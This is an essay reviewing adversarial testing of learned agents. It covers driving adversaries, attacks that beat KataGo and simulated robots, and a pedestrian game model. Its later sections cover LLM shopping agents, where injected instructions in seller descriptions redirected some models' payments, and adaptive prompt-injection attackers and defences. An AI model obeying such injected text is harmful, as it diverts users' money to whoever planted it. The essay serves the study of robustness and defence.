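The method in that paper, ADV-0, sets the adversary's objective to the exact negative of the driver's return, so the adversary gains from a crash but also from making the car stall at a junction or drift off its route. ADV-0 counts the slow and jerky rides that Fan and colleagues wanted to exclude as failures worth finding. This is reasonable in training, where the aim is to improve the driving as a whole, but it would be a poor choice for measuring collision avoidance.

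To keep the adversary plausible, the objective includes a penalty for departing from natural traffic, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best adversary under this penalty has a simple form. It chooses path y with probability

P*(y) = P₀(y) · exp(−J(y)/τ) / Z.

P₀(y) is the probability of the path in natural traffic, J(y) is the return the driver would get if it met that path, and Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The temperature τ determines how strongly the adversary prefers harmful paths.

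Suppose three paths are equally common in natural traffic and would give the driver returns of 50, 20 and −10. At a temperature of 20, their weights are e^(−2.5) = 0.08, e^(−1) = 0.37 and e^(0.5) = 1.65. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of about 0.04, 0.18 and 0.79. At a temperature of 100, the probabilities are about 0.24, 0.32 and 0.44, much closer to the equal probabilities in natural traffic. If the most harmful path were ten times rarer in natural traffic than the other two, the probabilities at a temperature of 20 would be 0.13, 0.60 and 0.27, and the adversary would usually choose the path with a return of 20.

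In the experiments, a temperature of 0.1 worked best. Lower values made the adversary overwhelm the driver early in training, and a value of 5 made the adversary too weak. These temperatures are hard to relate to the example because its returns are in the tens of points. At that scale, a temperature of 0.1 would select the most harmful candidate almost every time, unless the program first rescales the returns.

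Each round of training has four steps:

1. A network that generates traffic paths proposes a set of candidates for the hostile vehicle.
2. The program estimates the driver's return for each candidate by comparing it with the driver's own recent paths.
3. It picks a candidate using the exponential weights, and the driver trains against it.
4. The program updates the generator so that it proposes harmful paths more often.

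Step 2 avoids simulating every candidate, but its estimate doesn't account for how the driver would react to the new path. In a check with 12,800 full simulations, the estimate put 80% of candidate pairs in the right order. The attacks selected this way left the driver with an average return of 29.9, compared with 27.6 for attacks chosen by full simulation, so the shortcut makes the adversary only slightly weaker.

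Step 4 uses preference learning, a technique better known from training language models on human preferences. The program takes two candidates, a harmful path w and a less harmful path l, and adjusts the generator G to reduce

−log σ(τ · [log(G(w)/G₀(w)) − log(G(l)/G₀(l))]).

G₀ is the frozen original generator, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as G makes the more harmful path more likely relative to the less harmful one, compared with G₀. The update uses only which of the two returns is larger, so it can work with rough estimates. The program skips pairs whose estimated returns are too close together or whose paths are too similar.

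Preference learning makes the adversary moderately stronger. Against a driver trained with PPO, choosing among the original generator's candidates caused crashes in 36.3% of scenarios, and the updated generators raised this to 40.7% on average. Training takes 5.9 hours, compared with 4.0 for CAT on the same hardware.

### What the guarantee assumes

ADV-0 comes with a theorem about how well a driver trained this way will do in real traffic:

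J(π, real) ≥ J(π, adversary) − [γ√2 / (1 − γ)] · V_max · √D.

V_max is an upper limit on the size of the return, γ is the discount factor, and D is the average divergence between the adversary's generator and the original one. The idea is that if the adversary stays close to natural traffic, a driver that does well against it cannot do very badly in natural traffic.

The proof assumes that the original generator, trained on recordings from Waymo's cars, closely reproduces real traffic. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* states this requirement more loosely, saying that real events must lie near the generator's predictions, and concedes that even this is a strong assumption. If real traffic is only near the generator's predictions, the bound needs a further deduction for the distance between them, which nobody can calculate from simulation alone.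 The guarantee does not cover behaviour that is absent from the recordings.

The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99, the factor in square brackets is 140. Even for a small divergence of 0.01, the deduction is 140 × 0.1 = 14 times V_max, which puts the guaranteed return below the worst return possible. A companion theorem about safety costs, such as collisions, is equally loose. Another theorem shows that training settles at an equilibrium, but only if each side solves its own problem exactly at every turn. The paper presents the theory as motivation for the method, and at these magnitudes it can't be more than that, so any confidence in ADV-0 has to come from the experiments.

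### Requiring that someone could survive

Mei and colleagues published AlignADV in June 2026, and it tackles the problem of unwinnable attacks directly. For every attacked scenario s, it requires

max over π of J(π, s) ≥ δ,

meaning that at least one policy must achieve a return of δ or more. This makes avoidability a condition of training instead of something a tester checks after a crash.

No program can try every driving policy, so the test for whether a scenario is solvable uses a single hand-written expert policy. The expert knows the exact future path of every other vehicle. It brakes for a threat in front or to the side, and speeds up if a car is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear. A scenario counts as solvable if the expert completes at least 85% of the route without a collision.

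This check can be too lenient because the expert has foresight. It can also be too strict because the expert, like Xiao and colleagues' reference drivers, makes no emergency swerves.

AlignADV then uses preference learning to retrain the generator before the driver starts learning. Here the preferred path in each pair is the one the expert survived. Retraining cut the number of unsolvable candidates from 606 to 20, out of roughly 15,400. The attacks remained about as dangerous. The average minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was 0.58 seconds both before and after retraining.

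Only 4% of the candidates were unsolvable, but the adversary probably picked unsolvable ones much more often than that, because it picks the most dangerous of 32 candidates in each scenario.

### Choosing what to practise

AlignADV also trains the driver more often on scenarios it is likely to fail. A separate network predicts the current driver's chance of success in each scenario. Its inputs include the driver's actions in 149 standard test situations, which Mei and colleagues call a "behavioral fingerprint", and the actions the driver would take at 20 moments saved from an earlier drive through the same scenario. If the predicted chance of success is p, the scenario gets a weight of 1 − p. Three scenarios with predicted chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would make up about 7%, 33% and 60% of the training.

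The formula gives the most weight to scenarios the driver is most likely to fail, including any far beyond its ability, although Mei and colleagues describe this as matching the training to the driver's ability. The solvability requirement removes many of those, but a scenario that an all-knowing expert can survive may still be useless for training a beginner.

The predictor is right 72.9% of the time. In the tenth of scenarios where it is most confident that the driver will fail, the driver fails 88.5% of the time. Leaving out the fingerprint lowers these figures only slightly, to 72.8% and 87.4%, so most of the useful information seems to come from the driver's actions and estimated returns in the scenario itself.

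The experiments used the driving simulator MetaDrive, with 382 training scenarios and 98 test scenarios built from Waymo's recordings. Mei and colleagues trained the drivers with TD3 and averaged the results over several random seeds, but did not say how many. In ordinary traffic, the driver trained with CAT crashed in 16.0% of scenarios. Training with solvable attacks lowered this to 14.8%, and adding the predictor lowered it to 11.8%. Choosing scenarios by a fixed difficulty score or by the driver's past results gave 14.7% and 14.9%, about the same as choosing at random.

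The gains under attack were smaller. Training on solvable attacks reduced the crash rate from 35.8% to 33.3%, and adding the predictor reduced it to 31.4%. The second reduction could easily be luck. If there were five seeds, for example, it would be about one standard error.

AlignADV reports needing up to 40.6% fewer training steps than CAT. It took 564,274 steps to bring the crash rate in ordinary traffic below 16%, while CAT took 950,002. But CAT's final rate was 15.95%, so it only just got below the threshold near the end of its million steps, and a slightly higher threshold might have given a very different reduction. For a crash rate below 36% under attack, the reduction was 30.9%.

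The count also leaves out the preparation. If the expert drives through all 32 candidates in each of the 382 training scenarios, at up to 80 steps each, it takes up to about 980,000 simulator steps, more than twice the number saved. These steps need less compute because they involve no learning, and a developer could reuse the retrained generator for later drivers. For a single driver, though, the whole process may be no faster than CAT.

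### Working backwards from the crash

*Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) builds each attack backwards from the collision. It first sets the details of the collision, including its time, the angle of impact and the hostile vehicle's speed. A network trained to predict traffic both forwards and backwards in time then generates a path leading to that collision. Simple rules discard paths that turn too sharply or in which the vehicle mostly waits for its target. The method can produce many different crashes from one recording, whereas repeated attempts by CAT on the same scene gave nearly identical paths.

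In a test on 500 recorded scenes, every Adv-BMT attack hit its target, compared with 47% for CAT. Adv-BMT's hit rate is unsurprising, because the target followed its recorded path and Adv-BMT built each attack from a collision with that path. Adv-BMT's hostile vehicle also hit other traffic in 39% of scenes, compared with 27% for CAT.

Liu and colleagues then trained TD3 drivers in MetaDrive for a million steps, with eight random seeds for each method. In one set of experiments, they prepared one attacked version of each of 500 recorded scenes in advance. In another, the program kept generating new attacks based on the driver's recent paths. They tested every driver in 100 ordinary scenes and in 100 scenes with Adv-BMT attacks.

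Training on fixed attacks from older methods hardly helped. A driver trained without an adversary crashed in 30% of the attacked scenes, compared with 29% for a driver trained on CAT's attacks, 31% for SEAL's and 29% for STRIVE's. Xiao and colleagues' main reference driver could seldom avoid STRIVE's crashes, so unavoidable attacks may be part of the reason the training helped so little. A driver trained on fixed Adv-BMT attacks did better, at 25%, but it was the only one tested on the kind of attack it had practised.

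When the attacks adapted to the driver during training, the choice of attack method made no difference to the crash rate. The driver trained with adaptive CAT and the one trained with adaptive Adv-BMT both crashed in 22% of the attacked scenes, even though the CAT driver had not trained on Adv-BMT attacks. The CAT driver's improvement from 30% to 22% is unlikely to be due to chance, given eight seeds and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

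Adaptation may not be the cause, because a driver in the adaptive experiments also met many more distinct attacks than one trained on a single attack per scene. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues could have trained a driver on a large number of varied attacks prepared in advance.

### Trained with one adversary, tested with another

The ADV-0 experiments also ran in MetaDrive on Waymo recordings. They used six learning algorithms with five seeds each, and the figures below are averages over all six algorithms. "None" means the driver trained only in recorded traffic. Completion is the average share of the route the car covered.

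| Experiment | Adversary in training | Adversary in testing | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Completion, ordinary traffic | Crashes, under attack | Completion, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | None | CAT | 20.9% | 69.2% | 36.8% | 64.2% |
| ADV-0 | CAT | CAT | 18.3% | 72.0% | 31.3% | 66.7% |
| ADV-0 | ADV-0 | CAT | 15.9% | 74.2% | 27.1% | 70.4% |
| ADV-0 | None | ADV-0 | 20.9% | 69.2% | 37.4% | 62.2% |
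| ADV-0 | CAT | ADV-0 | 18.3% | 72.0% | 33.2% | 66.0% |
| ADV-0 | ADV-0 | ADV-0 | 15.9% | 74.2% | 28.9% | 69.5% |
| AlignADV | None | Not stated | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| AlignADV | CAT | Not stated | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% |
| AlignADV | AlignADV | Not stated | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |
| Adv-BMT | None | Adv-BMT | 14% | 72% | 30% | 60% |
| Adv-BMT | CAT, fixed | Adv-BMT | 14% | 71% | 29% | 62% |
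| Adv-BMT | CAT, adaptive | Adv-BMT | 10% | 74% | 22% | 63% |
| Adv-BMT | Adv-BMT, fixed | Adv-BMT | 11% | 73% | 25% | 63% |
| Adv-BMT | Adv-BMT, adaptive | Adv-BMT | 9% | 74% | 22% | 63% |

In these experiments, the drivers trained against adaptive adversaries crashed less in ordinary traffic and also got further along their routes, so any added caution did not stop them from making progress. They may have learned skills from the attacks that are useful in normal traffic too. Continued practice in ordinary scenes probably also helped. In AlignADV, for example, the chance that an episode includes a fresh attack rises from zero to 90% over the first half of training.

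The improvement also carries over to other adversaries. The ADV-0 paper tested its drivers against two more, SAGE and Heuristic. Compared with training in recorded traffic alone, training with ADV-0 reduced crashes by 23% against ADV-0, 26% against CAT, 22% against SAGE and 30% against Heuristic. Training with CAT reduced them by 15% against CAT, 11% against ADV-0, 9% against SAGE and 16% against Heuristic. The CAT driver's largest gain was against Heuristic, which it had never met, so these averages do not support the paper's claim that drivers trained with the older methods often do well against their own adversary and get worse against others.

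ADV-0 did not do better than CAT with every algorithm. With TD3, the driver trained with ADV-0 crashed in 18.7% of ordinary scenes, compared with 16.0% for the one trained with CAT. That gap may be due to chance, given five seeds and standard deviations of about 3 points, but ADV-0's advantage is still not certain for any particular driver.

AlignADV's results under attack are harder to interpret because Mei and colleagues do not state how they generated the attacked test scenes. If they used AlignADV's own generator, its driver faced the kind of attack it had trained on and the CAT driver did not. If they used CAT, AlignADV's driver had the harder test, which makes its lower crash rate more impressive.

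ADV-0 also fine-tuned two planners that had learned by imitating recorded drivers. Averaged over ordinary and attacked scenes, the crash rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3% for one and from 39.6% to 30.5% for the other. As with MAD-ARL, some of the improvement may come from the extra training alone.

Two other methods, CARRL and IGCARL (Fan and colleagues), also train a driving policy against an adversary, but the adversary alters the policy's inputs instead of controlling another vehicle. This training can make the policy less sensitive to false readings. It gives the policy no practice with a car that has really cut in, so success against altered inputs is weak evidence of robustness to hostile drivers.

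### A new adversary for the improved driver

All the adversaries in the table are fairly similar. Each changes or adds one vehicle in scenes from the same set of recordings, uses the same simulator, and fixes the vehicle's path before the episode begins. A driver that copes with four of them may still fail against one that works differently.

The hardest test is to train a new adversary against the improved driver, which MAD-ARL did not do. ADV-0 came closest by testing drivers against two versions of its adversary, a stronger one with preference learning and a weaker one without. The driver trained with full ADV-0 had an average return of 44.6 against the weaker version and 43.5 against the stronger one, a loss of 2.5%. A driver trained without preference learning lost 4.9%. So the training seems to protect the driver against a stronger opponent of the same kind. The table's tests against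 ADV-0 must have used the weaker version, since the results in the main comparison are identical to those for the adversary without preference learning.

The small loss against the stronger adversary is much better evidence of robustness if that adversary trained from scratch against each finished driver than if it learned alongside the driver. An adversary that learned alongside the driver spent most of its training on earlier versions, whose weaknesses the driver has since fixed. Even training from scratch is not a very powerful search for new weaknesses, since preference learning raised the PPO driver's crash rate by only about 4 points over choosing among the original candidates.

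Another test used naturally dangerous scenes from the recordings instead of an adversary. With reactive traffic, the ADV-0 driver had near misses in 63% of them, compared with 83% for the CAT driver and 90% for the driver trained without an adversary. The ADV-0 driver also braked and accelerated more smoothly. But a near miss means a dangerous approach without a collision, so a driver could lower its near-miss rate by crashing more often. The comparison doesn't rule this out because it doesn't include collision rates.

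Training against vehicles on fixed paths may also lead the driver to learn a habit that an adversary could exploit. If cars that start to cut in always finish the move, the driver can learn to steer behind them as soon as they start. An adversary that reacts during the episode could start to cut in, wait until the driver is steering behind it, and then swerve back.

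## What do the results suggest for agents whose counterparties adapt?

A simulated adversary that starts to cut in and then swerves back is reacting to the tested car, but its policy doesn't change between encounters. People and some programs learn from one encounter to the next. How much we can infer about counterparties that adapt from a driving benchmark depends on when they learn.

### When the other side learns

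Suppose adversary α₀ makes a driving policy crash, and the developer retrains the policy to get π₁. Let J(α, π) again be the average harm that α does to π. If the attacker is not retrained, the test measures J(α₀, π₁). Both MAD-ARL and Srinivasan and colleagues tested their retrained drivers this way.

If the attacker retrains after each defence, the test approximates max over α of J(α, π₁), which can be much higher than J against a fixed attacker. Few driving studies do this. *Investigating Adversarial Policy Learning for Robust Agents in Automated Driving Highway Simulations* alternates attack and defence during training, and ADV-0 comes close by testing against a stronger version of its own adversary.

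A counterparty can also learn during the interaction. Its policy αₖ at the k-th encounter depends on what happened in the first k − 1, and the harm J(αₖ, π₁) may grow from one encounter to the next. None of the driving benchmarks described so far tests a finished car against such a road user. The nearest measure is Behzadan and Munir's count of the training episodes an adversary needs, but their adversary needed hundreds, while a person may guess a car's habits after watching it once.

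If the car's policy π₁ is frozen and every encounter starts afresh, a road user who learns can never do more harm in an encounter than the best response to π₁. This true worst case is an upper limit for the learner, but the score from a trained adversary may fall short of it. The speed of learning also matters, because a weakness that anybody can copy from a video is more urgent than one that takes a million simulated crashes to find.

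### Winning without playing well

Games provide the best evidence on retrained attackers, because researchers can repeat the attack as often as they like. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, a robot learned to beat a runner by lying on the ground. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the runner's training. The runner had learned by self-play against earlier versions of its opponent, but none of them had used this tactic.

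In a wrestling game, a robot that falls over loses, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring instead of lying down. One opponent fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other opponents, the kneeling adversaries won 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary trained wrestlers did.

The researchers then retrained the runner against its adversary, which cut the adversary's wins from almost nine games in ten to about one in ten. However, the runner forgot how to play against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents reduced the forgetting, but the normal blocker still won about nine percentage points more often than before the retraining.

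New adversaries defeated both retrained runners, winning at least as often as the first adversary had. The first had made the runner fall without touching it, while the new ones lay in its path and tripped it. Retraining seems to have fixed the runner's weakness to the first kind of attack but left it vulnerable to attacks that use physical contact.

### Attacking a superhuman Go program

These robots were not especially skilled, so a better player might have been harder to fool. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested the same idea on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture stones by enclosing them completely. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and a tree search to check them. Search is measured in visits per move,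 and a few dozen are enough for superhuman play.

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They trained an adversary in games against a frozen KataGo, and the adversary learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win. This gave it some wins to learn from, which Timbers and colleagues' chess attacker lacked.

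The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

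Repeating the attack on the protected program produced a different adversary, which lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is typically 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The "cyclic" attack took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. It won 97.3% of games against the unprotected program at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million visits, where each move can take over an hour. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be between about 58% and 84%.

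The adversary is a poor player and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the adversary's game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. For comparison, Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match in which the world's strongest professional received two stones and extra time from KataGo, to give both sides roughly equal chances.

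The adversary needed thousands of days of processor time to find the ring attack, but a person was able to learn it from the records of the adversary's games alone. Once someone has published an attack, developers may therefore underestimate the risk if they judge it by the processor time needed to train an adversary.

### Defend, retrain, repeat

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won again with a slightly different version of the same attack.

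In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after more training and tried two others. One had the attacker and defender take turns learning for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table adds two results from Wang and colleagues for the unprotected program and two for the May 2023 network. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence study.

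| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | First ring attacker | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| None | First ring attacker | 10 million | 72% |
| Attack positions, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| Attack positions, May 2023 | Retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 27% |
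| Attack positions, May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed against an attacker that trained again, but they made attacks harder, especially when the defender searched more. The separately trained attacker beat the nine-round defender at 512 visits but hardly ever at 4,096. The ninth attacker in the series, which had followed the defender through every round, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. It had used more than five times as much computing as the separately trained attacker, so either its experience with the defender or its extra training could explain the difference.

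The table shouldn't be read as a ranking of the defences. The May 2024 network had more training against the attack than the December 2023 one, yet it lost twice as often at 65,536 visits, presumably because it faced a better attacker. Within the nine-round series, three intermediate defenders looked fairly safe against the attackers trained for them. The ninth attacker then beat all three, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. A driving benchmark that trains one adversary per car could likewise make a car look safe when its adversary was just poorly trained.

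Nearly all the reliable attacks were variations on the ring. They differed in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. These changes make little difference to a human defender, but the network failed to handle each new version. Another, quite different attack got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and was trained with 6% of the compute used to train the defender.

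Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took relatively little computing. Over their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. At a minimum, then, a driver retrained against one adversary should have a low crash rate against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program explores little when its opponent has the same habits. The self-play drivers in the previous sections could have similar blind spots, but results from Go alone cannot show whether they do.

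### Does more training close the gap?

Two later studies of other games give a mixed answer. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program trained by self-play to play Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. A best-response agent won about 1.0 unit per round against a frozen version of Solly with 10,000 training steps, but only about 0.25 against frozen versions from later in training. Longer self-play made Solly harder to exploit, at least for this kind of attacker.

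*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar test on the strongest policies from several two-player training methods. Almost all of them were harder to exploit than a policy that had trained alone, but a PPO attacker eventually won more than half its games against every one. None of the methods produced a policy close to a Nash equilibrium, at which neither side can gain by changing only its own policy.

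These results are consistent with the Go results, where defences made attacks harder but not impossible. None of these results shows that a developer can stop testing after enough rounds.

### Opponents that learn during the game

Some poker programs are counterparties that learn while they play. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents one that receives a history of earlier hands against the same opponent. The program trains against strong players, deliberately weak ones and its own past versions. Those past versions also keep a history, so the program practices against opponents that adapt to it.

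*StratFormer* (2026) trains a program in two phases. The program first learns to recognise different kinds of opponent from up to 250 consecutive hands, while playing close to an equilibrium strategy, which is safe but does not punish mistakes. It then learns to exploit its opponents' weaknesses. Training pushes it fully towards the best response when those weaknesses are large, but keeps it closer to the safe strategy against a sound opponent, because trying to exploit a mistake that isn't there exposes the program to losses.

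Both programs can adapt during a match without changing their networks, because each network takes the record of past hands as input and plays differently as that record grows. A car tester could build an adversary the same way. The adversary would train against many driving policies, with a record of its earlier encounters with each one, and then face a new car. The tester would compare the harm the adversary causes in the first, tenth and hundredth encounters. An increase would show that the car's habits are easy to learn.

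The tested agent could adapt as well. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attacker is still looking for a weakness. For self-driving cars, this conflicts with the practice of validating a policy and then freezing it. Developers might hesitate to allow such updates because the runner forgot how to play against its normal opponent. An attacker could also try to manipulate the updates so that the car learns to drive badly.

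### A pedestrian and a car that always stops

Pedestrians can adapt to a self-driving car without a training run. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to study how they might do so. It models a crossing without a signal as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both want to avoid a crash. In the model, the pedestrian waits for an ordinary car but crosses in front of a self-driving one because, as Millard-Ball is quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, the self-driving car "will not be drunk or distracted" and will follow the law.

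Some invented payoffs show how this works. Suppose a pedestrian gets 1 point for crossing first, 0 for waiting and −100 for being hit. If the car yields with probability p, stepping out is worth on average

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−100) = 101p − 100.

The expected value of stepping out is positive when p, the probability that the car yields, is above 100/101, or about 0.990. If the car yields 98% of the time, stepping out is worth −1.02 points, and the pedestrian waits. At 99.5%, stepping out is worth 0.495 points, and the pedestrian goes. A greater fear of injury raises the threshold. If being hit counts as −10,000 points, the threshold is about 0.9999, but a car that always stops still exceeds it.

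Reliable caution therefore gives people a reason to exploit it, and a somewhat more reliable car can even hit more people. If every pedestrian knows p and has the original payoffs, nobody steps out in front of the 98% car, so it hits nobody, but everyone steps out in front of the 99.5% car, which hits five people per thousand crossings. A benchmark with fixed pedestrians would rank the 99.5% car as safer, because it fails only a quarter as often when someone steps out. Real pedestrians differ in their fears and beliefs, so the number stepping out would rise more gradually as cars became more reliable.

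Pedestrians cannot easily learn from experience how often the car yields. Someone would have to see it yield at about 300 crossings in a row to conclude, at 95% confidence, that it yields at least 100 times in 101. But the pedestrian in Millard-Ball's model relies on knowing how the car is designed, which requires no trials. News reports and videos could also shape what pedestrians expect without trials, whether or not they are accurate.

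The car has no good way to restore the threat. In the example, it would have to fail to yield at least once in 101 crossings, which no operator could defend. It would be easier to change the pedestrian's payoffs. For instance, a 20-point fine enforced one time in ten would lower the pedestrian's payoff by 2 points on average, which is more than the gain from crossing first. Where pedestrians have the right of way, though, they can't be fined for stepping out because it is legal.

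According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball expects that pedestrians will be able to "act with impunity", which could slow self-driving cars in cities and discourage people from using them. He also thinks it could lead to neighbourhoods that favour walking, although a delivery company may see the pedestrian's gain as simply a fault in the car.

All of this is a prediction from a model. Researchers could test it by comparing how often people step out in front of recognisable self-driving cars and ordinary cars at the same crossings, and repeating the count over months. If people are learning that self-driving cars will stop for them, the gap should widen. The comparison would also have to account for the cars' speed, because people may step out in front of any slow car.

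A video of someone blocking a car shows that the tactic can work, just as a crash in an adversarial test shows that a crash is possible. It does not show how often people do this or whether it has become more common. Operators could measure both from their cars' recordings if they also counted the times someone could have blocked a car but did not.

### Programs that buy and sell

Agents built on language models also deal with counterparties that can gain from learning their habits. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which some agents shop on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses. A shopping agent can search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive order proposals and pay. The market has up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are fictional building contractors and Mexican restaurants.

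An order counts as a success only if it includes everything the customer asked for. The customer's utility is then

U = V · F − P,

where F is 1 for a complete order and 0 otherwise, P is the price, and V is twice the average price of the requested items. A customer who wants a meal with an average price of $10 gains $11 by getting it for $9, and loses $9 by paying that for the wrong meal.

The researchers gave some businesses manipulative descriptions that used fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about competitors' food, or one of two strengths of prompt injection. A prompt injection places instructions, such as an order to choose this restaurant, in text that the agent should treat as information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of these almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most, though strong injection had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models,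 injections often redirected all payments to the manipulative business. These are models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Agents also had a more general weakness that counterparties could exploit without deception. They chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 with contractors, the figures were 60% and 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

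If the offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing when the agent takes the first one. But a seller may learn that the agent does this, as a pedestrian may learn that a car always stops. In the $10 example, a fast seller could ask $19 and leave the customer with a gain of $1 instead of $11. The shopping agent knows the average price, so it might refuse. The study did not test this, because its market was static and no agent learned from earlier sales.

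People wrote the manipulations in advance and did not adjust them to the model under test, so they are weaker than the adversaries in driving benchmarks. Sonnet 4.5's good result shows that these particular texts failed, as the old ring attacker failed against the patched KataGo.

### Attackers that rewrite their text

*AutoDojo* (2026) tests prompt injections with an attacker that adapts to the defence. If a developer trains a detector on its attacks, the attacker searches again for wording that the new detector misses. The strongest defences in its tests, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where the details of an agent's actions may come from instead of trying to recognise malicious text. For example, such a defence could bar an agent from taking a bank account number from a stranger's message, however persuasive the message is.

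There is a parallel in Go, where the rule against early passing stopped the passing trick completely and the attacker had to find another kind of weakness. Training on examples of the ring attack still allowed new versions of it. A rule that removes an option seems to hold up better than learned recognition of attacks, but it protects only against attacks that need that option.

*AutoDojo* reports each result from a single run, on the grounds that one successful attack is enough to show a vulnerability. This reasoning holds for defences that failed, but single runs are weaker evidence for ranking the defences that did well, because another run of the attacker might have succeeded.

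*GPT-Red* (2026) trains attackers and defenders together, so that the attackers keep adapting as the defenders improve. The defenders became more robust in tests outside their training. Attackers trained against frozen defenders did better against those models but worse against others. A harder test would be to freeze the improved defenders and train a new attacker from a different starting point, as has been done in Go.

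### From the road to other agents

Learned policies in all these settings fail in situations that were rare or absent in training, such as the off-road adversary in MAD-ARL, the robot on the ground and the ring of stones. However, an unfamiliar situation is seldom enough to cause failure. Random opponents almost never beat Gleave and colleagues' runner, even though they produced activity in its network almost as unusual as the adversary did. A developer of any such agent therefore needs to search for harmful behaviour as well as collect unusual cases.

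Scores also depend on the attacker in every setting, whether they measure a car's crash rate, a Go program's losses or a shopping agent's payments to dishonest sellers. A report on any of them should state how the attacker trained, for how long, and whether it trained again after the last defence was added.

Defences against false observations may not work against hostile agents. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on teams in the strategy game StarCraft II that used agents belonging to neither side. A defence designed for manipulated environments had no effect on these attacks. Similarly, a third car could disturb two others at a junction if neither had planned for it.

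Physical limits may make driving easier to defend than text, because a car can change its speed and direction only so fast, while a message can contain almost anything. Gleave and colleagues found some support for this. Their adversaries did much worse in wrestling matches between four-legged robots, whose joint positions take 15 numbers to describe, than between humanoids, which take 24, though four-legged robots may also be harder to knock over. A narrow choice of moves did not protect KataGo, whose attackers could only place a stone or pass. But a game of Go lasts for hundreds of moves, which gives an attacker far more combinations than a few seconds at a junction.

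Traffic law gives testers a starting point for deciding which crashes count against the car. A market test needs a similar standard, since no shopping agent can detect a lie it has no way to check. Bansal and colleagues compare their agents with simple buyers that know only some of the facts, such as prices but not whether a restaurant has parking. Such a buyer could serve as a reference, like the careful driver in Xiao and colleagues' study. If the simple buyer avoids a loss using only what the agent could have found out, the loss was avoidable.

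Drivers and sellers differ most in what they gain from harming the other side. A crash hurts both drivers, so few people will cause one on purpose, while a dishonest seller keeps the customer's money. An adversary that seeks only the victim's loss is therefore a more realistic model of some sellers than of most drivers. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) calls such an adversary's actions against its own interests self-sabotage, and notes that the victim may learn nothing useful from them.

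The earlier junction game shows the problem. A car scores 2 points for going first, 1 for waiting while the other goes, 0 if both wait and −10 for a crash. If an adversary's only goal is to lower the tested car's score, it goes when the tested car goes and waits when it waits. The tested car then gets −10 for going or 0 for waiting, so the best it can learn is never to go. A selfish driver would instead go when the tested car waits and wait when it goes.

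To model a road user who learns to take advantage of a cautious car, a tester could reward the adversary for its own progress and penalize it for any crash. Wachi's adversary was rewarded for its own driving, but also for the tested car's failures. Without that second reward, the adversary would learn to cut in or step out only where the car reliably gives way, and the tester would measure lost time as well as collisions.
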